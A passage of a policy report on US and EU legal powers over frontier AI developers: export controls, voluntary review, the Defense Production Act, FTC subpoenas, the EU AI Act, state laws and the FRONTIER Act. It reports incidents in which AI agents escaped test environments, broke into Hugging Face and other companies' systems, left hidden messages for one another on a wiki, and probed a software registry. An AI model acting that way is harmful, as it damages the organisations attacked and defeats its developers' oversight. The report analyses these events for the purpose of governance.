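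Anthropic's argument about other models is the most serious one for designing a safety rule. If several models had the same weakness, withdrawing only one did little to reduce the danger and sent customers to competitors. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing the company, but without a written standard, officials have trouble showing that it wasn't.

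Export law is a narrow safety tool. Commerce can forbid transactions with foreigners, attach conditions to a licence, and punish violations. It has no general power under export law to make a developer run tests, report incidents or share findings with rivals. It got such promises from Anthropic by offering to lift the controls. It can't easily restrict a dangerous model that a company uses only internally with American staff. Export law is also of little help once a developer has published a model's weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that such open models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

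One bill before Congress would make its own procedure for restricting models exclusive, which would close off this use of export law.

### The "voluntary" review scheme

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a much gentler approach. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a scheme with these steps:

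1. The government develops secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the computer systems that hospitals, banks and other essential services rely on.

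The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September, two months before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

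Trump's order creates no penalty for refusing. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing them. But another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the letter of the order, though the demand fitted poorly with its spirit.

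Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if the developer does not take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear who will do the technical work. Staffing was already a problem at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chris Fall left in July after three months as head of the center.

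On 14 July the White House announced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software weaknesses that AI finds. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to go over the review framework. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that only companies that chose to take part would see the details. The administration completed the framework that month and was still keeping it private in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

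Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a hostile government could learn from them and a developer could train a model to pass them. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify, because companies outside the scheme can't find out what the government expects of them and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat rivals equally. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers were already complaining in August.

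The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September added promises about internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board will "aim" to have met to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

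### GPT-5.6 and the force of a request

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, its newest model, shows most clearly how voluntary the review was. In late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release. On 26 June OpenAI released a preview only to government-approved partners. CAISI ran further safety tests, and OpenAI made the model generally available about two weeks later.

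A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light" and told reporters that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally accurate, but the government had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, so OpenAI could reasonably expect trouble if it refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for testing but complained in a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

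Neither the GPT-5.6 delay nor the September accord had any legal force. The delay probably still counts as compelled cooperation, unlike the accord, because OpenAI faced a credible threat in June. The government got two weeks of extra testing without issuing an order, citing a law or defending its reasons in court.

Informal requests are convenient for officials but a poor basis for a lasting system. They leave no public record for a court or Congress to examine. They work best on companies that have a lot to lose from a dispute with the government, which are not always the companies with the most dangerous models. A future administration that doesn't worry about AI could stop making them without changing any law.

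### The Defense Production Act: information and priority orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry towards national defence. Its definition of national defence has since grown to include protecting critical infrastructure, so the Act could plausibly cover AI models that can break into power grids or banks. Three of its powers matter for AI developers.

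The first power, Section 705, lets the government require companies to answer surveys, hand over records and give testimony. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which was more than the models then on the market had used. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft and provide the results of safety tests. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports.

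Commerce never completed that rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. No court ruled on opponents' objection that Congress wrote the Act to keep the armed forces supplied, and that requiring regular safety reports on a commercial product went beyond that purpose.

Section 705 lets the government demand information about what a developer has done, such as the results of past tests. It probably doesn't let the government require new tests, and it doesn't let it block a release because the results are bad. The maximum fine for wilfully refusing to answer is only $10,000, but the law also allows up to a year in prison, which executives may take more seriously.

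A second power, in section 101, lets the government place a priority order, which the company must accept and fill before other customers' orders. In March 2020 Trump used this power to push General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. Officials could use it to get priority access to computing capacity for safety tests, or to a model that a developer was selling to others.

A priority order makes a company produce something, so it is an awkward way to make one stop. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, possibly including computing power, but controlling the civilian market for a material requires special findings about scarcity and defence needs. Under the ordinary rules for priority orders, a company can also refuse to supply something it does not sell. That exception became important in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted a version of Claude that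 Anthropic was not offering.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop these limits. He threatened that if it did not, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

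Hegseth chose the label and announced it in late February, and the department formalised it in March. According to Gold's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026), Anthropic sued and had won at least one early ruling by June. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies had meanwhile signed agreements to supply AI to the military.

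Because Hegseth never carried out the second threat, no court has decided whether a priority order can force a developer to remove safeguards. Hegseth could have argued that Anthropic already sold Claude to the government and that the limits were only terms of use. Anthropic could have replied that a model without those limits was a different product, especially if making it required new training.

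The dispute shows the risk of using emergency powers for AI safety. Hegseth used the threat to try to make Anthropic loosen its limits, and four months later Lutnick used a different law to make it tighten them. Neither law defines a safe AI model, so Anthropic could not have used either one to predict the next demand. A statute that stated its safety purpose would not prevent every abuse, but a court could check an order against that purpose.

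The label took away a customer and pressured defence contractors to avoid Anthropic, but it could not directly compel the company to do anything. Anthropic could decide that keeping its limits was worth the loss. A developer with little military business would have even less reason to give in.

### Section 708: bringing rivals together

The third power in the Defense Production Act comes closest to the cooperation between developers that Amodei proposed in September. Under section 708, the government can bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement", and companies that follow it get a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The procedure is roughly this:

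1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, then calls the companies together. Government staff attend the meetings and keep a record, and the public normally gets notice of them.
3. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
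4. The government supervises the companies as they carry out the agreement, which expires after at most five years unless officials renew it.

During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to set up an agreement that let manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. Normally, rivals that agreed on which hospitals to supply first would risk an antitrust case. The agreement did not take effect until August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency.

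AI developers could use the same procedure to exchange warnings about dangerous abilities, run joint tests, or perhaps agree to hold back a certain kind of model until they had all met a standard. The attorney general could more easily make the required finding for shared warnings than for an agreed delay, which restricts competition far more. The defence covers only what companies do within the agreement, so it would not protect a company that used the meetings to fix prices. A company that relies on the defence has to prove that it qualifies.

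Section 708 removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to cooperate, but it can't make any company join an agreement. If five developers agreed to wait and a sixth refused, the sixth could release its model and take their customers. Officials would need other pressure, such as another export order, to bring it in.

It does have the practical advantage of being permanent. The powers to demand information and place priority orders expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so any use after that date depends on a further extension. An administration that wants regular safety reports from developers for many years would be unwise to rely on a power that can expire.

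### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

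The FTC enforces a law against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, including AI companies. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model and then skips the tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even if no law required the testing.

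A subpoena can obtain facts that a developer would not publish, such as internal messages about whether to delay a release. The developer can object, but a court can order it to comply. Unlike the secret review framework, a subpoena doesn't require the developer's consent. The FTC can also question several rival developers about the same kind of incident.

The FTC's power to act on the answers is more limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice, but it has no power to approve models before release. It can also seek a settlement, as it did with Facebook in 2012. That settlement required independent assessments of the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over charges that it had violated the terms. A similar settlement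 could require an AI developer to admit independent evaluators for 20 years, with substantial penalties if it refused.

Such a settlement would bind only the company that signed it, and the FTC would first need strong enough evidence of a violation to make the company settle. The law is also limited to protecting consumers, while some of the worst AI accidents would hurt people who had never used the model. The FTC can argue that harm to those people is unfair too, but deception is usually easier to prove.

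The FTC's priorities can also change with its leadership. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company that designs a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might be deceiving its customers. A developer can lower its risk of a deception case by promising less about safety in public, which is the opposite of what the accord and review scheme are meant to encourage.

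## Binding AI safety laws in the European Union and US states

The European Union and three American states have passed laws written for frontier AI developers. Export controls, the Defense Production Act and consumer law all predate frontier AI, and officials have had to apply them more broadly to cover it. The EU's law is the strongest, because officials can demand full access to a model and order it off the market. The state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents promptly. All four laws make developers cooperate with an authority but do little to make them cooperate with one another.

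### Which models the EU law covers

The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model it considers equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws, so the EU's stricter rules would normally cover a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while California's would not.

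Article 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people deliberately try to make it do something dangerous.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
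- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

A developer must tell the Commission when it is building a model of this kind, but it does not need a licence to release one. It can rely on its own tests, and the AI Office has to find any problem and step in.

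### The code of practice

The four duties leave many details unspecified, such as how much testing is enough. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that covers some of these details. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes down which levels of risk it will accept, sends the AI Office a report on each new model, and in most cases lets outside evaluators test the model.

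Article 55 allows a developer to use the code to show that it complies, at least until the EU has a formal technical standard. A developer that refuses to sign still has all four duties and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that the copyright rules went too far and that other parts would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

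Kaplan had a point, since the code contains details that the Act does not, such as reporting deadlines in days. But a code that only repeated the Act would not have told developers what they had to do. Signing also benefits a company, because the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

### From a request for information to a withdrawal

The Commission can increase the pressure on a developer in five steps:

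1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand safety documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to state a purpose and a deadline. The AI Office can hold informal talks first.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or use independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access for this.
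3. **Demand measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. **Restrict or withdraw the model.** The same article lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The word is misleading, because a developer that refuses can be liable for a fine.
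5. **Fine the developer.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what they tested and prepare for it next time. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at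 least the previous 12 months.

The EU's access resembles the employee-like access that Anthropic offered evaluators in September 2026, except that a developer can't withdraw it when the results are inconvenient. The EU's access is also limited to a particular evaluation, whereas Anthropic's offer was permanent.

The same regulation lets the Commission issue an interim order to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it might struggle to block a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. A developer could also challenge the power, since Article 93 doesn't mention interim orders and the Commission created this one in procedural rules.

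### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. During the first year, the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the Commission still describes as its first choice.

Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also widened the AI Office's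 authority over products a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. The office can therefore usually supervise both a developer's model and the agent or chatbot the developer builds on it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) noted that the requests were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

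In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the Commission was investigating both because their agents had broken into other organisations. Constantin (2026) summarises the report in *AI must remain under human direction*, writing that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office found them insufficient. The case illustrates what a legal power adds to voluntary cooperation. A formal request lets the AI Office choose the questions instead of leaving the company to decide what to disclose, and a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

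The next steps need many more people. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, more than twice as many as the two teams have together.

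Enforcement can also anger the US government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most frontier developers are American, so the Commission should expect a similar reaction if it withdraws one of their models from the market.

### Which incidents did OpenAI have to report?

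Three incidents in 2026 tested the EU's reporting duty, and OpenAI's agents were responsible for all of them.

After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public. It went public two days after noticing the suspicious activity, so the Commission knew within two days. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials, Anthropic also told the Commission before the public about its own incidents, in which Claude models got into three companies' systems during tests.

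A second incident took much longer to become public. From 11 May to 2 July, OpenAI's agents left results and hints for one another on a little-used German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported that outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

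Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident. Asked about the wiki, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when. Less than two weeks later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily settle the question.

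In the third incident, in May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. The Commission told Euractiv it had received no formal report.

OpenAI may not have broken the law in the last two cases, because the duty is unclear in two ways. One is how bad an incident has to be before a developer must report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused any of these. The code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but developers may not have to report a model that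 behaves in an unintended way without doing measurable damage.

It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models that a developer has not released. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the duty did not apply. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

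The wider reading has reasonable arguments behind it. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's "development", and the Act's preamble refers to incidents that development causes. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the attack, so the duty might apply because of the second model if it was already on the market. Still, a developer deciding whether to call the AI Office shouldn't need to work through these arguments. The most capable models are usually internal, and the EU could amend the Act to say explicitly that it covers internal models.

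Better wording would not help companies detect incidents, and they can't report what they haven't noticed. Outsiders uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. Both measures help when somebody inside the company knows about an incident, but finding incidents that nobody there has noticed requires monitoring that the AI Office can check.

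### California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers pay for a yearly independent audit.

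| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Much the same group |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same documents | Much the same documents |
| Incident report due | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
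| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The three laws are deliberately similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the other two. A developer can therefore write one framework for all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national framework.

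A safety framework is a developer's account of how it will manage "catastrophic risks", such as a model helping somebody kill many people with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The states require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety standards, rather than setting the standards themselves.

Vague promises can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking ability. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. As with the FTC's deception cases, a developer can avoid such accusations by promising less.

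The Illinois audit should catch broken promises more reliably than a watchdog reading public documents. But according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditor checks whether companies follow their own standards, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could still pass. New York originally passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it.

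State penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the fine in Illinois is at most $3 million, even for a repeat violation. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. California's fine alone won't deter a developer that gains more than $1 million by breaking a rule, even if the developer is sure to be caught. State law probably works more through embarrassment and the risk that a broken promise will become evidence in a lawsuit.

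None of the three state laws gives officials a routine power to test a model themselves or take it off the market.

### Federal attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill failed that December.

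Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

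A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Trump's order did not stop states from passing new laws, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law seven months after it. Several of the federal bills of 2026 would override at least some state rules, which could weaken developers' duties if the federal replacement were mild. SB 53 offers a gentler solution by letting California accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, which a developer can then follow instead.

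### One incident under two laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU's code, and a hospital group in Spain and California uses one of the developer's released models as an agent to manage medicine supplies. At 9 am on a Monday, the developer discovers that the agent has bypassed its restrictions, broken into patient records and changed some doses. Patients in both places are seriously ill, and the agent is still running.

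- **Hour 0, Monday.** Both clocks start. The EU code counts from the moment the developer knows that its model was involved, and California from the discovery of the incident. Neither sets a number of hours for stopping the agent, although the EU requires the developer to reduce the risk.
- **Hour 24, Tuesday.** The developer must have warned the police or another suitable public safety authority in California, because patients are in imminent danger. It owes the EU no report yet.
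- **Hour 48, Wednesday.** The code's shortest deadline expires. It applies only to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospitals have backups, so the developer can reasonably say that the disruption is reversible.
- **Hour 120, Saturday.** The AI Office must have a first report, because the agent committed a serious cybersecurity breach.
- **Hour 360, Tuesday of the third week.** California's Office of Emergency Services must have a report on the incident.

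After that, the EU code requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. California has no similar timetable for updates.

The EU deadlines are a little odd because a break-in must be reported faster than a death. If the agent had harmed the patients without breaking into anything, the developer would have had 15 days to report under the code, or ten if a patient had died. A developer that hasn't signed the code has no fixed deadline, but the Act requires it to report "without undue delay".

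For an incident after 1 January 2027, the developer would also have to meet 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois if those states' laws covered it. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* says Illinois reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. For many incidents, 72 hours would then become the effective deadline nationwide, because a developer that has written one report has little reason to delay another.

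If the agent broke in but hurt nobody, the EU's five-day deadline could still apply. California probably wouldn't require a report, because its definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This exception doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

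California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. But developers usually have to report an incident only if it injures someone. EU law can require a report without an injury, but it may not cover internal models. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, by an unreleased model that injured nobody, might not have to be reported under either law.

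### Would a rival find out?

In the hospital example, the developer's rivals might learn nothing from the authorities for months. The EU report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. All of them must protect trade secrets, and the Act does not require them to share the lessons with other developers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its emergency office must publish a summary without names, but only once a year, so the lesson from a February incident could take 11 months to appear.

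American nuclear operators learn from one another much faster because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shares the lessons from their incident reports and checks that plants act on the most important ones. The AI laws require developers to report incidents, but they don't require anyone to share the lessons or check that developers act on them.

Even the victim of an incident may not know whose AI system caused it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified itself as the developer five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other developers could have started checking their own test environments on 16 July if they had known that the agent had escaped from a developer's test.

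A voluntary agreement partly fills the gap. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about security flaws, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members used the agreement in practice. Developers outside the forum have no right to the information, and the agreement carries no legal penalty for members that withhold it.

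The laws do more to create common standards. The companies that signed the EU code's safety chapter follow the same commitments, and the state laws make developers publish frameworks that rivals can read and copy. Illinois auditors may also work for several developers and spread good practices among them, as long as they keep each client's secrets. This is cooperation, but it is slow and mostly concerns procedures, so it doesn't help much when a company discovers that its agents can do something nobody expected.

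The AI Office could go further without a new law. If a developer under investigation offered to share its findings with rivals to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission could make that promise binding under Article 93. The office could also write its own warnings from the reports it receives, leaving out the company's name and any trade secrets. For instance, a warning that test agents could reach the open internet through a software registry would reveal little about anyone's model, and other developers could check their test environments the same day.

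## The FRONTIER Act and competing US bills

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, six members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the government suspend a dangerous AI model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would also require developers to report incidents and the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Other members have proposed milder and much harsher bills, and Congress had passed none of them by early December.

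### Which developers and which dangers

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company's duties grow in tiers with its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and each tier includes the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Added duties |
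| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed independent evaluator |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. The bottom tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded company with no products would still have to report incidents.

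Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem as training gets more efficient. Assuming efficiency triples every year, two years later a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶, and the bill would not cover the new model.

Most of the bill's stronger measures apply only to "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

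- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced this risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That test could be lenient. For example, a model expected to bring $300 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. Few people would accept those odds from a power station. The people at risk also may not be the ones who benefit.

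### Reports within 72 and 24 hours

A developer would have 72 hours to send the Commerce Department an incident report after learning enough to reasonably believe that one of four things had happened:

- somebody gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, changed them or stole them
- a catastrophic risk led to actual harm
- the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

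If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Only one of the four triggers requires actual harm, so the bill would cover some incidents that California's law misses. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, so its report would have been due by about 22 July, a day after it told the public. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer that can switch off its agents could argue that it still controls them after they have left their test environment.

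The report would have to include only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use, though officials could require more by regulation. The Canary analysis points out that the bill gives officials no subpoena power to investigate further. In aviation, by contrast, one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes and can demand evidence.

### Evaluators with a licence

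A new under secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the independent evaluators. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed evaluator and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules that protect its secrets.

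The evaluator would report at least every six months, and the under secretary could demand extra assessments. The bill sets out what happens next:

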